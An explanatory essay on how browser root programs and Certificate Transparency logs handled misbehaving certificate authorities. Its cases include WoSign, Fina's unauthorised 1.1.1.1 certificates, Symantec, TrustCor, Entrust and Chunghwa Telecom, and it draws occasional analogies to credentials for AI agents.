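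Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a draft, called a precertificate, to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its public list within a set time. The CA puts the timestamp into the final certificate. Many browsers now reject certificates that lack timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). In 2016 Chrome required timestamps only for EV certificates, so just six of the 62 had them.

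The log's operator regularly signs a short digest computed from all the entries. Anyone who has kept an older digest can check that the log still contains all the earlier entries unchanged, so the operator cannot delete or alter an entry without being detected. Other organisations run monitors, programs that search the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates for their names.

A log does not check whether the applicant controls the domain, so it can record a misissued certificate but cannot prevent its issuance. It also cannot revoke certificates. A log's timestamp is only a promise to publish the certificate, which a dishonest operator could sign and then break. Mozilla therefore told WoSign and StartCom that, if they wanted to return, every certificate would need timestamps from a Google log and from a second log that neither of them controlled. Logs also expose misissuance only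 if somebody reads them. If issuers logged agent credentials, the furniture maker could discover that a thief had obtained a credential in its name, but perhaps only after the hinges had shipped.

To spare existing customers, Mozilla rejected only certificates with a notBefore date after 21 October 2016. WoSign had falsified this field before, so Mozilla relied on the many people now watching and said it would drop all the roots at once if anyone found more backdating. WoSign had proposed issuing only in China, but Mozilla replied that its Chinese users deserved the same standard as everyone else. Apple had already acted when *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) announced Google's decision on 31 October. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled the complete removal of the roots for January 2018.

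### Why Mozilla rejected an auditor

Mozilla decided to accept no more audits from WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young. The decision appears in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, a public plan by Wilson (2016), the head of Mozilla's root program. Markham added in the same discussion that the ban was permanent and worldwide but covered only the Hong Kong branch.

Mozilla's stated reason was that the auditors had missed several problems they should have detected, and it cited two. First, in April 2015 Google had noticed faults in WoSign's certificates, including missing or incorrect policy identifiers in most or all of them. One field reserved for verified facts about the customer contained an advertisement. Second, a screenshot in WoSign's September 2016 incident report suggested that one of its servers ran software from December 2011, although the audit criteria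 required security patches within six months.

The first example is damning because almost any sample of certificates would have contained the fault. The second is weaker evidence against the auditors, because it concerns one utility program and Mozilla did not consider the missing patches especially severe. Mozilla did not blame the auditors for missing the backdating.

The procedure was rough too. Mozilla's written policy allowed a gentler course, in which the auditor explains how it will avoid repeating its mistakes and the CA undergoes another audit. A few hours after Wilson posted the plan, a participant asked whether Mozilla would send its findings to Ernst & Young. Markham replied the next day that this was a good idea and he would try to find out whom to tell, so Mozilla had apparently not asked the firm for its side. Still, the ban gave auditors a reason to fear root programs, not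 only the clients who choose and pay them.

### What an audit can find

WoSign's audit reports listed 1,132 SHA-1 certificates with expiry dates later than the rules recommended, which WoSign had declared to the auditors, and 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers. They did not mention the bugs that let applicants get certificates for other people's domains. WoSign argued that such bugs were "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that a CA must disclose its problems to the auditor, and that WoSign knew this because it had disclosed others. Mozilla was right about WoSign's duty, but an audit that depends on disclosure is least likely to find problems when the CA lies.

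Auditors also work from samples. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk (2025), audits of Entrust, a large CA, were supposed to review roughly 3% of its certificates, and CAs select the samples themselves. Even a random 3% sample would miss all the bad certificates about 15% of the time if there were 62 of them, and about 69% of the time if there were 12.

The reports also come late. Root programs allow 92 days after the audited period ends for the auditor's letter, so a fault on the first day of a twelve-month period can go unreported for 15 months, even if the auditor finds it. The German CA D-Trust missed the 92-day deadline by 12 days in January 2026.

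Yet audits cover things that no outsider can see. A public log shows which certificates exist, but not who can enter the room where the CA keeps its signing keys, or whether staff install patches and keep proper records. When Mozilla asked WoSign which certificates had gone through a faulty domain check, WoSign listed 72, but a customer noticed that his was missing from the list. WoSign then admitted that its system had not recorded the detail needed to make a complete list. An auditor could have found that gap before anyone needed the records.

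CAs also try to avoid bad audit reports. Issuing SHA-1 certificates without permission would have led to a "qualified" audit, one that records breaches, and browsers might then have rejected it. Mozilla thought that StartCom backdated Tyro's certificate partly to avoid a qualified audit. Mozilla still relied on audits after the scandal. Its terms for WoSign's return included an audit by a different firm and a full security audit of its certificate-issuing systems.

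### Fina, 2025: twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

In September 2025 the public logs exposed a CA that had been passing its audits for years. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, uses the network address 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates domain names into network addresses for millions of devices. Devices may contact the service by that number, so its certificate has to include it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a state-owned Croatian agency that runs a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Perincic, writing for the agency in *Financijska agencija (Fina)*, said that staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests and that Fina had destroyed the private keys. A thirteenth certificate was for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle.

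To exploit one of these certificates, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence of such an attack, but it could not confirm that Fina had destroyed the keys, and it could not have detected some kinds of interception.

The certificates were in public logs, but the alarm came more than 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns its customers about this kind of misissuance. The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that named network addresses, and Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because they were too noisy. Its staff also misjudged two private warnings. On 3 September, Zhang (2025), an outside researcher, reported three certificates that were still valid to Mozilla's public mailing list in *Incident Report*. Cloudflare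 contacted Fina and Microsoft that day. Microsoft blocked the certificates within about nine hours, before Fina had revoked the last of them.

Other readers of the list found more faulty Fina certificates in little more than a day. These contained private network addresses, incomplete names and spaces in domain names. Fina had been issuing certificates without linting software, which automatically checks for such errors.

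Fina's auditors had an easier task than finding a dozen certificates in a sample, because the problem was visible in Fina's published statement of practices. Since June 2019 the statement had allowed test certificates on the live system, although it also promised to follow the Baseline Requirements. External auditors came every year, and the paragraph was still there in 2025. Fina's *Legislation, Documents and Conformance Certificates* lists an audit attestation dated 23 June 2025, by which time Fina had issued eight of the twelve certificates. Perincic replied that an ETSI standard provides for test certificates, which may be why nobody objected, but audits are supposed to be good at checking documents. Fina's internal checks also missed the test certificates, because staff had accidentally left them out of the sample.

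The Croatian supervisor ordered a new audit by a firm that had never examined Fina. Fina still had to find and hire the firm itself, under public procurement law. It received the report in February 2026, five months after Zhang's message.

Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not, so users of Microsoft's Edge browser were exposed and Firefox users were not. This does not prove that Mozilla was more careful, because its tracker still showed Fina's application as under verification. The user pma had applied years earlier, in *Add Fina Root CA certificate*, and been told of a "huge backlog".

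Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers require log timestamps, but most software that looks up domain names does not, and it would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs. In late 2025, Perincic disclosed that Fina had not logged 33 of its valid certificates, all for payment services. In March 2026, Microsoft's root program proposed that CAs disclose every incident publicly from April (Goodley, 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*). It planned rules on "audit integrity" for the second half of the year and left a list of approved certificate logs for a later update.

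## Symantec, 2015 to 2018: removing an issuer that much of the web depended on

DigiNotar mainly served the Netherlands, and browser makers dropped it within days. They took almost two years to remove Symantec, an American security company that had bought several of the oldest CAs and sold certificates under the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust, Equifax and RapidSSL brands. In January 2015, Symantec accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates by volume, according to a Google proposal that Markham (2017) forwarded to Mozilla's mailing list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

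### A test certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015 Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google's staff found it in the public logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. It appeared in the logs because it was for an EV certificate, which Chrome had required CAs to log since January.

The precertificate came from internal testing, and Symantec dismissed three employees. Symantec said it had reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates dating back to 1995 and found only two further cases. It reported 23 improper certificates, which affected Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, replied that Google had found several more using the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and reported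 another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. The latter were less dangerous because they had no real sites to impersonate, and the Baseline Requirements had permitted such tests until April 2014.

Google was more troubled that Symantec could not work out the extent of the problem even after an audit. It required Symantec to log every certificate of any type that it issued from 1 June 2016. Outsiders had no complete record of the ordinary certificates issued before that date.

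### Partners who could issue certificates

A CA can delegate checking applicants to a registration authority, often a local firm that knows the language and the business records. Symantec let some of these partners handle every step, including issuing certificates. From 2013, the four partners that could do this were CrossCert in Korea, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. Their certificates did not record which partner had approved them, so a browser could not distinguish certificates approved by CrossCert from those approved by Symantec itself.

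On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. He had found them by searching the logs for words such as "test". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, which had issued them for its own tests and its customers' tests (Medin, 2017, *Symantec Response T*). Symantec's software had flagged the requests, but CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to override the flags. Symantec did not review overrides, and these would not have stood out if it had, because most flags were false alarms that staff cleared every day.

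Symantec relied on yearly audits to check that its partners followed the rules. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists the problems with those audits. Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016, and a later audit found badly trained staff issuing certificates over an insecure network. Certisur had no audit against the Baseline Requirements. CrossCert had cut the scope of its audit to save money, and its auditor, the Korean branch of Ernst & Young, did not mention this in the report. Medin pointed out that the 127 certificates all dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so CrossCert's latest audit could not have caught them. That is a fair defence of the auditor, but it also shows why Symantec needed another check besides yearly audits.

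Some large customers ran their own intermediate CAs under Symantec's roots. One of them, the bank UniCredit, broke the rules for months without a proper audit. Symantec told UniCredit to stop issuing certificates, but revoked its CA only after the bank issued another one in October 2016. Mozilla also noticed that a partner's bad audit did not count against Symantec in Symantec's own audit.

### What 127 and 30,000 counted

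On 23 March 2017 Ryan Sleevi announced Google's plan to phase out Symantec's existing certificates. He wrote that the number of misissued certificates had grown from a reported 127 to at least 30,000. TechTarget reported that Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and insisted the number was 127.

Symantec's count of 127 covered the certificates that Ayer had found and Symantec had confirmed as improper. Google's figure closely matches the number of active certificates that the four partners had approved. Symantec listed 13,521 for Certisign, 10,603 for CrossCert, 4,430 for Certsuperior and 2,935 for Certisur, a total of 31,489. Google treated all of them as suspect because Symantec had not properly supervised the partners.

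"Misissuance" is a strong word for a certificate that may well have gone to the right applicant, and Google did not show that most of the 30,000 certificates went to the wrong ones. But the figure of 127 was a minimum, because it came from one outsider's search for a few telltale words. CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were also incomplete, so for a number of certificates nobody could confirm that it had done them correctly.

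The choice of number mattered because the Baseline Requirements oblige a CA to revoke certificates that it knows were issued against the rules. Of the 127 certificates, Symantec revoked the 31 that were still valid. It decided in February to end the partner programme, and it began to recheck the partners' other certificates without revoking them first. It redid CrossCert's checks from scratch, but for the other three partners it reviewed their own records, whose reliability depended on the partners. Medin argued that revocation disrupts customers and should be kept for "clear security risks". Sleevi asked whether Symantec believed it could ignore rules it disagreed with. Mozilla was kinder, calling the shutdown of the programme "swift and comprehensive", though it thought that only luck had prevented the same trouble at the other partners.

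### Why removal could not be immediate

Firefox's usage data showed Symantec certificates in 42% of certificate checks. Google warned that this overstated the likely damage, because busy sites with automated renewal weighed heavily in the figure. Symantec said it secured more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions, but gave no source.

In its proposal, Google gave several reasons against sudden removal. Users would see so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them, and they would blame any browser that acted alone. Some websites also served old devices that accepted only the oldest roots. Symantec owned many of those roots, so these sites could not simply move to another CA.

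Google therefore proposed to lower, in steps, the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. New Symantec certificates would also be limited to nine months, and Chrome would treat Symantec's EV certificates as ordinary certificates for at least a year.

Symantec (2017) responded on 26 April with objections from its customers, including banks, retailers, hospitals and government agencies. Some had devices or mobile apps that accepted only Symantec's certificates, so switching would mean rewriting the software on each of them. Others used the certificates throughout their internal networks, often without records of where. Customers estimated that planning a move to another CA would take many months, and in some cases years. Symantec added that many of these companies did not allow employees to discuss security in public forums,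 so the debate had under-represented them. This was plausible, but browser makers were again learning about subscribers' needs from a CA with a financial interest in the outcome.

Symantec offered more audits instead. Outside auditors would examine its active EV certificates and its review of the partners' certificates. It would also have quarterly audits until four in a row were clean. In *Google's past discussions with Symantec*, Sleevi (2017) replied that a company could game an audit by narrowing its scope. Google put more weight on whether a CA disclosed problems promptly and fixed them completely. Sleevi praised GoDaddy and DigiCert for doing so even when it disrupted their customers.

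Symantec's complaint about the process was stronger. According to Symantec's *Issue V*, the company told browser makers in 2016 how it would wind down two badly audited CAs, then heard nothing for more than six months. Mozilla conceded that it had not commented. It had also not objected to the faults listed in Symantec's 2015 audit reports, and it accepted that it could not reasonably punish Symantec for those reports alone. Jakob Bohm, a regular on Mozilla's mailing list, argued that Symantec deserved milder treatment than WoSign because nobody had shown deliberate deception.

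### The staged plan

In April Google had suggested to Symantec that another established CA issue certificates on its behalf while it rebuilt its systems. Symantec would sign the substitute's key with its old roots, so that old devices would keep working. Symantec would still deal with customers, but the substitute would do all the checking.

Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla was not convinced, writing in the discussion *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, begun by Markham (2017), that her most serious concerns were about Symantec's outside partners and that she would prefer Symantec to do the checks itself under extra audits. Google's terms, however, required the substitute to accept that any misissuance on Symantec's behalf would count as misissuance by its own CAs, which would put its own place in the root stores at risk. The partner programme had lacked this safeguard. Issuers of agent credentials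 could adopt the same rule when they delegate checks.

On 27 July 2017, Google settled the dates for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec certificates. It set them out for website owners in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Chrome carried out the plan.

| Date | What Chrome stopped accepting | What subscribers had to do |
|---|---|---|
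| 1 December 2017 | Certificates issued by Symantec's old systems after this date (enforced from Chrome 65) | Order new certificates from DigiCert, the substitute issuer, or another CA |
| About 17 April 2018, Chrome 66 | Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 | Replace them, preferably before the test version came out in mid-March |
| From about 23 October 2018, Chrome 70 | All remaining certificates from the old systems | Replace them, even if they were recent replacements |

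The oldest certificates lost trust first because Symantec had not had to log most of them. A shop that replaced one in August 2017 with another from Symantec's old systems had to replace it again within 15 months. Switching to a different CA avoided the second replacement. Certificates based on Symantec's earlier checks could last no more than 13 months.

Chrome's developer tools began showing warnings in October 2017. Google reminded website owners again in *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), two weeks before Chrome 66. The final step reached a small share of Chrome 70 users first, then the rest over several weeks. Mozilla planned matching steps for Firefox 60 and 63.

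The plan exempted a few independently run CAs under Symantec's roots. By April 2017, Google and Apple were the only customers left in that programme. The exemption was defensible because Symantec's staff did not operate these CAs and auditors examined them separately. But Google was writing the terms of the removal, and those terms exempted a CA that Google itself ran.

On 1 August Mozilla warned that a change of owner would not be a reason to reconsider the timetable. The next day Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and a roughly 30% stake in DigiCert. According to Symantec, the sale closed on 31 October. DigiCert took over checking and issuance, and Symantec never built the new system that was supposed to help it regain trust.

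### What Symantec's size bought

Google had first suggested August 2017 as the date to start rejecting the oldest certificates, and Mozilla had proposed 1 December. Google chose April 2018 partly because many companies freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year. Alex Gaynor replied on Mozilla's mailing list that owners could replace their certificates before the freeze, and that a CA should not benefit from how long its own case had taken. Another participant wrote that Symantec was still playing "too big to fail".

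Eric Mill accused Symantec of aggressive tactics. In July it had urged customers to replace older certificates before 8 August, although Google's proposal at the time would not have rejected any existing certificate until 31 August. Mill thought it plausible that Symantec was deliberately alarming customers to strengthen its negotiating position, but said it might just have been disorganised.

Mozilla could have kept to December, but J.C. Jones argued that this would do little for the security of the web while Chrome's much larger user base remained exposed. He also argued that Mozilla would have to spend months explaining why some sites worked in Chrome but not in Firefox. Mozilla adopted Google's later dates because moving first would have broken websites for Firefox users alone, though Markham said this was not the outcome Mozilla would have preferred. Two years later, the strictest browser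 maker did set the limit for everyone, when Apple shortened certificate lifetimes.

Symantec's size therefore seems to have given it more time. Mozilla rejected new WoSign certificates starting the month it announced its decision, while Symantec's old systems could issue acceptable certificates for four months after Google's final plan. WoSign's lies may explain some of that difference. Symantec still lost its place as a CA, but it left with $950 million, so the same prospect might not frighten another large issuer very much.

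### Root stores that could not copy the decision

Google and Mozilla wrote special code to reject some Symantec certificates and accept others. Much other software uses copies of Mozilla's root list without that code. Mozilla warns anyone who copies the list to follow its decisions and take their own precautions, but Ma and colleagues found that few did so reliably.

One study collected 619 dated versions of ten root stores and matched each to the version of Mozilla's list that it most resembled. Alpine Linux had the smallest lag, averaging 0.73 substantial versions behind Mozilla. Debian and Ubuntu were about two behind, Android more than three, and Amazon Linux nearly five. Amazon Linux dropped Certinomis, a CA that Mozilla had removed for serious violations, 630 days after Mozilla did. The reasons for such delays were unclear.

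Symantec's case showed that copies of the shared list could not record partial distrust of a root, a problem that faster updates would not have solved. Firefox began its gradual distrust in 2018, but the shared list did not reflect it until 2020, when Mozilla added a cut-off date to twelve Symantec roots. Only certificates issued before that date remained acceptable, and only until they expired. The copies had no field for such a date. Most were plain collections of root certificates, in which a root was either fully trusted or absent.

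Debian and Ubuntu deleted eleven of the twelve roots within days. Users complained that their software had stopped working. NuGet, a Microsoft tool for distributing software packages, broke because it relied on the roots to verify signed code, a use that Mozilla's list did not cover. Debian then restored the distrusted roots with full trust. Node.js skipped the Symantec change and so also kept two unrelated roots that Mozilla had removed in the same update, one of them for policy violations.

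The danger from the restored roots was probably modest, because DigiCert now controlled them and the old certificates were expiring. If the issuer had been hostile or compromised, the same choice between breaking software and trusting everything it issued would have been much worse. Root programs have since used cut-off dates against Entrust and other CAs, but copies of a root list can't apply these dates if they have no way to store them. Apple's policies kept even Google from enforcing its Symantec rules in Chrome on iPhones.

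A decision to exclude some of an issuer's credentials takes effect only in software that can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose the hinge supplier learns that an agent-credential issuer remains acceptable, except for credentials issued after June or approved by one careless partner. If its order system can only accept or reject the whole issuer, the supplier must either turn away honest customers' agents or keep taking orders from doubtful ones. To avoid that, each credential would have to carry a reliable issue date and the name of the firm that approved it, and the supplier's software would have to use both.

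## Entrust and others, 2022 to 2025: removal for a record of poor conduct

Between 2022 and 2025, root programs excluded four CAs without evidence of a hacked server, a backdated certificate or an attack using their certificates. TrustCor was removed for its ties to a company that spread malware and for its answers to questions about those ties. Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock were removed because, in Google's view, they kept breaking rules and did not improve. The browser makers had to judge from each CA's record whether it would behave well in future.

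| CA | Root program | What it stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| TrustCor | Microsoft | Certificates from 1 November 2022 on, according to TrustCor |
| TrustCor | Mozilla | Certificates dated after 30 November 2022 |
| TrustCor | Google | All certificates, from about 7 March 2023 |
| Entrust | Google | Certificates first logged after 11 November 2024 |
| Entrust | Apple | Certificates first logged after 15 November 2024 |
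| Entrust | Mozilla | Certificates issued after 30 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Google | Certificates first logged after 31 July 2025 |

### TrustCor: who owned the company

TrustCor was a small CA registered in Panama that also ran MsgSafe, an encrypted email service. In November 2022 the researchers Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman told Mozilla's mailing list that TrustCor shared its corporate officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had distributed a software component containing spyware. Developers had built this component into Android apps. A test version of MsgSafe's app also contained it, and this was the only undisguised copy the researchers had ever found.

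Neither Mozilla nor Google found any certificate that TrustCor had misissued. Mozilla (2022) gave TrustCor until 22 November to explain its ownership. Google also asked about TrustCor's auditor, which audited no other publicly trusted CA. The auditor's statements described operations in Toronto, although TrustCor's data centres were in Phoenix. IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) reports that The Washington Post had found the company's postal address was a mail drop in a UPS store and that its website still listed a leader who had died months earlier.

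Rachel McPherson, who ran TrustCor's CA operations, replied that a contract developer had added the component without permission, to an app that never got beyond testing. She said the two companies had shared a group of passive investors until 2021. She argued that it did not matter who the owners were, because an agreement kept them away from the CA. She declined to describe the group's legal entities in detail, on her lawyers' advice.

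The story about the developer is plausible, and one participant who had worked with TrustCor in the CA/Browser Forum praised its security work. The claimed separation is harder to accept, because McPherson ran both the CA and MsgSafe from day to day. Also, if outsiders don't know who the owners are, they cannot check a promise that the owners will not interfere.

Mozilla decided that a CA could not have close ties to a distributor of malware. It also saw little benefit to offset the risk. TrustCor had justified its place in the root store largely by the value of MsgSafe, which advertised end-to-end encryption while its web version sent messages to the company's servers in readable form. Google put the burden of proof on TrustCor and concluded that the discussion had not shown why continued trust was justified. It announced that it would remove TrustCor completely, so existing certificates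 stopped working as well.

McPherson's best objection was that governments and defence companies also owned CAs in the root stores, and that some of those governments had terrible human rights records. Neither decision contained a general rule about owners, so a CA with awkward shareholders could not tell whether its ownership was acceptable.

### Entrust: the same promises twice

Entrust had been a public CA for more than two decades. Its final troubles began when it misread the rules for EV certificates. Mozilla (2024) considered the resulting incidents relatively minor at first, but Entrust then deliberately kept issuing the faulty certificates and was slow to revoke them. The Baseline Requirements allow 24 hours to revoke certificates with serious faults and five days for the rest.

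Entrust had done this before. It once issued 395 certificates to a large international organisation with "NA" where the state or province belonged, and another time issued 322 EV certificates with the wrong jurisdiction. It revoked both batches late. In 2020, after another late revocation, it made seven promises to Mozilla, including that it would never again decide not to revoke, would plan to meet the deadlines, and would recommend automated renewal to customers.

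On 7 June 2024, at Mozilla's request, Entrust submitted a report on its failures. A participant on the mailing list numbered the promises Entrust had made in 2020 and matched them to the new plan, which repeated several in nearly the same words. One new item was to start educating customers about revocation by the end of July, four years after Entrust had promised to notify them of its duty to revoke. Other participants noticed that Entrust charged extra for its automation tool, which would have made it easier to replace certificates on time.

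Entrust's president and chief executive did not dispute the main facts in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024). He admitted that the company had given customers extensions that the rules did not allow, described some of the errors as "non-security related", and listed reforms, including a new board to review changes. The individual errors, such as a missing province, were fairly harmless. The stronger argument for exclusion is that a CA that cannot replace certificates with harmless errors in five days may well fail to replace dangerous ones in 24 hours. Entrust said it could revoke on a large scale, yet it had also attributed earlier failures to the small number of staff with authority to start a revocation.

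Mike Shaver, a regular critic of Entrust on the list, argued that a CA's main responsibility is to the web's users, not its own customers. Another participant replied that a CA's shareholders might disagree. Entrust's customers paid it and wanted more time, while the people who relied on its certificates paid nothing and had no contract with it. Issuers of agent credentials will face the same pressure if the furniture maker pays them and the hinge supplier only relies on the credentials.

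Google acted first, citing six years of compliance failures, broken commitments and a lack of measurable progress in its notice of 27 June 2024. Mozilla finished reviewing Entrust's report before it decided. On 31 July, Ben Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had already broken. Apple's date in the table comes from DigiCert, a competitor that was trying to win Entrust's customers.

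A week after his first response, Wilkinson said in *Restoring Trust* (2024) that Entrust aimed to return to Chrome's root store. In the meantime, Entrust arranged to vet applicants for SSL.com, another CA, which would check domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and take responsibility for any incidents. By the end of January 2025, Sectigo had acquired Entrust's certificate business (*Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, 2025).

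### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock: a charge without particulars

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. Google cited "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" and a loss of integrity, but named no incident. It reused, almost word for word, the sentence in which it had accused Entrust of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Trey Ford of the security firm Bugcrowd, quoted by Information Security Buzz, contrasted Google's notice with Mozilla's detailed explanation in the Entrust case.

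Readers had to find the evidence in public incident reports. Chunghwa runs the CA for Taiwan's government websites. In 2024, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, a misread rule led to faults in more than 6,450 of that CA's certificates, and the CA could not revoke them all within five days. A report in Bugzilla (2025), Mozilla's public bug tracker, describes a second failure, in which Chunghwa reused old domain checks when it moved government certificates between two of its systems. This time, once it had started, it revoked more than 11,800 certificates in about two hours. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who writes about CAs, wrote that Netlock had left an intermediate CA out of the shared CCADB register for over a year, failed to revoke a misissued certificate, and missed required weekly updates on an incident.

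According to Focus Taiwan, Chunghwa said that it had adjusted some procedures too late for Chrome's new policy, and that neither faulty certificates nor leaked keys had caused its removal. It told the Taipei Times (2025) that it had since completed every update Google had asked for, but that Google went ahead with the removal anyway. Chunghwa's and Google's accounts can both be true, because Google was judging how long Chunghwa took and how often it failed, and late compliance does not change that record. But Google did not say which failures counted, so outsiders cannot check Chunghwa's answer against them.

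Taiwan's government had prepared better than the Dutch government in 2011. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism*, the government heard of the problem early and in March began adding certificates from a second source to its websites. Chunghwa also reissued its customers' certificates before the cut-off, finishing on 25 July 2025, according to Jing and Chen (2025) in *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26*. They reported that the new certificates could last up to a year and that Chunghwa hoped Chrome would trust it again by the second quarter of 2026. On that schedule, many customers would never have seen a warning.

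Mozilla was changing its settings for one of Chunghwa's old roots, according to Jing and Chan (2025) in *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs*. They say rumours that Firefox had also begun to distrust the company were not entirely accurate.

### How Chrome refuses only new certificates

Google could act against Entrust and Chunghwa within months because Chrome had a new way to enforce a cut-off, using log timestamps. Mozilla's older method relies on the certificate's start date, which WoSign had falsified, so Mozilla warned both WoSign and TrustCor against backdating.

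*How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (Adrian, 2025) describes how a browser maker picks a cut-off date for a CA's root. The browser then accepts a certificate under that root only if it has at least one log timestamp from on or before that date. An Entrust certificate logged on 10 November 2024 works until it expires, up to 398 days under the limit at the time, while one logged on 12 November fails. Entrust could write an earlier start date into the second certificate, but it could not forge the log operator's signature on an earlier timestamp. A dishonest log operator could backdate a timestamp for Entrust, but Adrian replies that outsiders can audit the logs, that nobody has found such a case, and that browsers could require every timestamp to predate the cut-off.

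The method works because CAs now log nearly every certificate that browsers accept, and because certificates expire within about a year. Neither was true when browser makers began to remove Symantec, a process that took Google 19 months. Entrust's removal took four and a half months, and its customers could buy from another CA at their next renewal.

The date can also be in the past. If a CA learns that an intruder got in on 10 July, browsers can refuse certificates logged from that day on and keep accepting older ones. This would have helped with DigiNotar, which could not list its false certificates. The method works only if investigators know when the break-in began.

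The threat of removing a CA should be more credible when a browser maker can spare existing websites. The browser maker then has less reason to fear angry users, and the CA can no longer rely on the disruption to its customers to protect it. Adrian reports that neither Entrust's removal nor that of another CA, GLOBALTRUST, caused unexpected warnings. SSLMate, which sells certificate monitoring, had predicted that Entrust's removal would be more disruptive than intended. Adrian wrote less than four months after the cut-off, when many older Entrust certificates were still valid, so this evidence is incomplete.

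Entrust was also a small test of the method. In March 2019 it had about 98,000 unexpired certificates in the logs, fewer than one in a thousand of the total. Nobody has yet used the method against a CA as large as Symantec was. By 2026, though, cut-off dates had become routine, and Google set one for Firmaprofesional too.

With this method, browsers keep accepting a doubtful CA's existing certificates for months, and the CA can issue a last batch just before the deadline, as Chunghwa did. That is tolerable when the CA is careless but not when it is hostile. For the method to work with agent credentials, they would need, like web certificates, a date signed by someone other than the issuer and a short lifetime.

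### Counting the failures

Hurst calculated that browsers distrust a CA once every 1.23 years on average. He does not show the calculation. The 14 events he lists in *Exploring Browser Distrust*, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, run from 2011 to 2024, a rate closer to one a year. The events also vary in severity. In one French case, Google withdrew trust only from an intermediate certificate.

In Adrian's list, poor handling of incidents is a cause of distrust in two of the six cases before 2019 and in six of the eight since. Most of the later cases came before Chrome could use log timestamps for cut-offs, so the new method cannot explain the shift. Adrian argues that logging made stolen CA keys less valuable to attackers, because a false certificate now has to appear in public before browsers will accept it. Break-ins became a rarer cause of distrust, and repeated rule-breaking took their place.

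Serrano, Hadan and Camp examined failures of every size in a larger study, *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*. They read more than 1,300 reports, mostly in Mozilla's bug tracker, discarded those that did not concern a CA's failure or lacked sufficient evidence, and kept 379 incidents up to early 2019. They sorted each incident by type and cause, and recorded whether the CA had reported it voluntarily.

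Incorrect or badly formatted certificate fields made up 39% of the incidents. Software bugs caused 24%. In 18%, the CA misread the rules or didn't know them, and in another 14% it knew the rule but put its own business or testing needs first. CAs reported only 18% of the incidents themselves, though the share rose from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018.

Incident counts and self-reporting rates are a poor guide to which CAs get removed. DigiCert's roots had by far the most incidents, 60, and were not removed. Entrust's had eight, and Entrust had reported six of them itself, which tied for the highest self-reporting rate in the study. Larger CAs have more opportunities to fail, and more errors are found when more people search the logs. Entrust was good at admitting mistakes in 2019, but it was removed five years later because it had not corrected them.

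### Is it fair for a root program to judge?

TrustCor complained of decisions made without notice, and Serrano and colleagues warned that root programs concentrate power and create conflicts of interest.

1. A root program writes its own rules, decides whether a CA has broken them, and sets the penalty.
2. The CA cannot appeal to anyone outside the root program.
3. Exclusion by one large browser can end a CA's business.
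4. Google also runs a CA, so it may gain when a competitor leaves.
5. Anyone with such power over others owes them notice, reasons and an impartial hearing.
6. Root programs therefore treat CAs unfairly, even when they reach the right decision.

The claim about rules fits some cases better than others. Entrust broke the Baseline Requirements, which CAs vote on, and was one of the voters. Chunghwa acknowledged falling behind on a policy that Google had written alone. CAs almost certainly have no appeal, since Serrano and colleagues found that the other major root programs, like Google's, can remove a CA at their own discretion.

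Browser makers reply, as Mozilla did over DigiNotar, that no CA has a right to be included. Google requires each CA to provide Chrome's users with value that exceeds the risk it brings, and Mozilla applies a similar test. This is reasonable, since a browser maker should not have to expose its users to a CA it doubts. But when a company with roughly 65% of the browser market removes a CA, it is also deciding whether that CA can stay in business, so the CA can still have a fair claim to know why it was removed.

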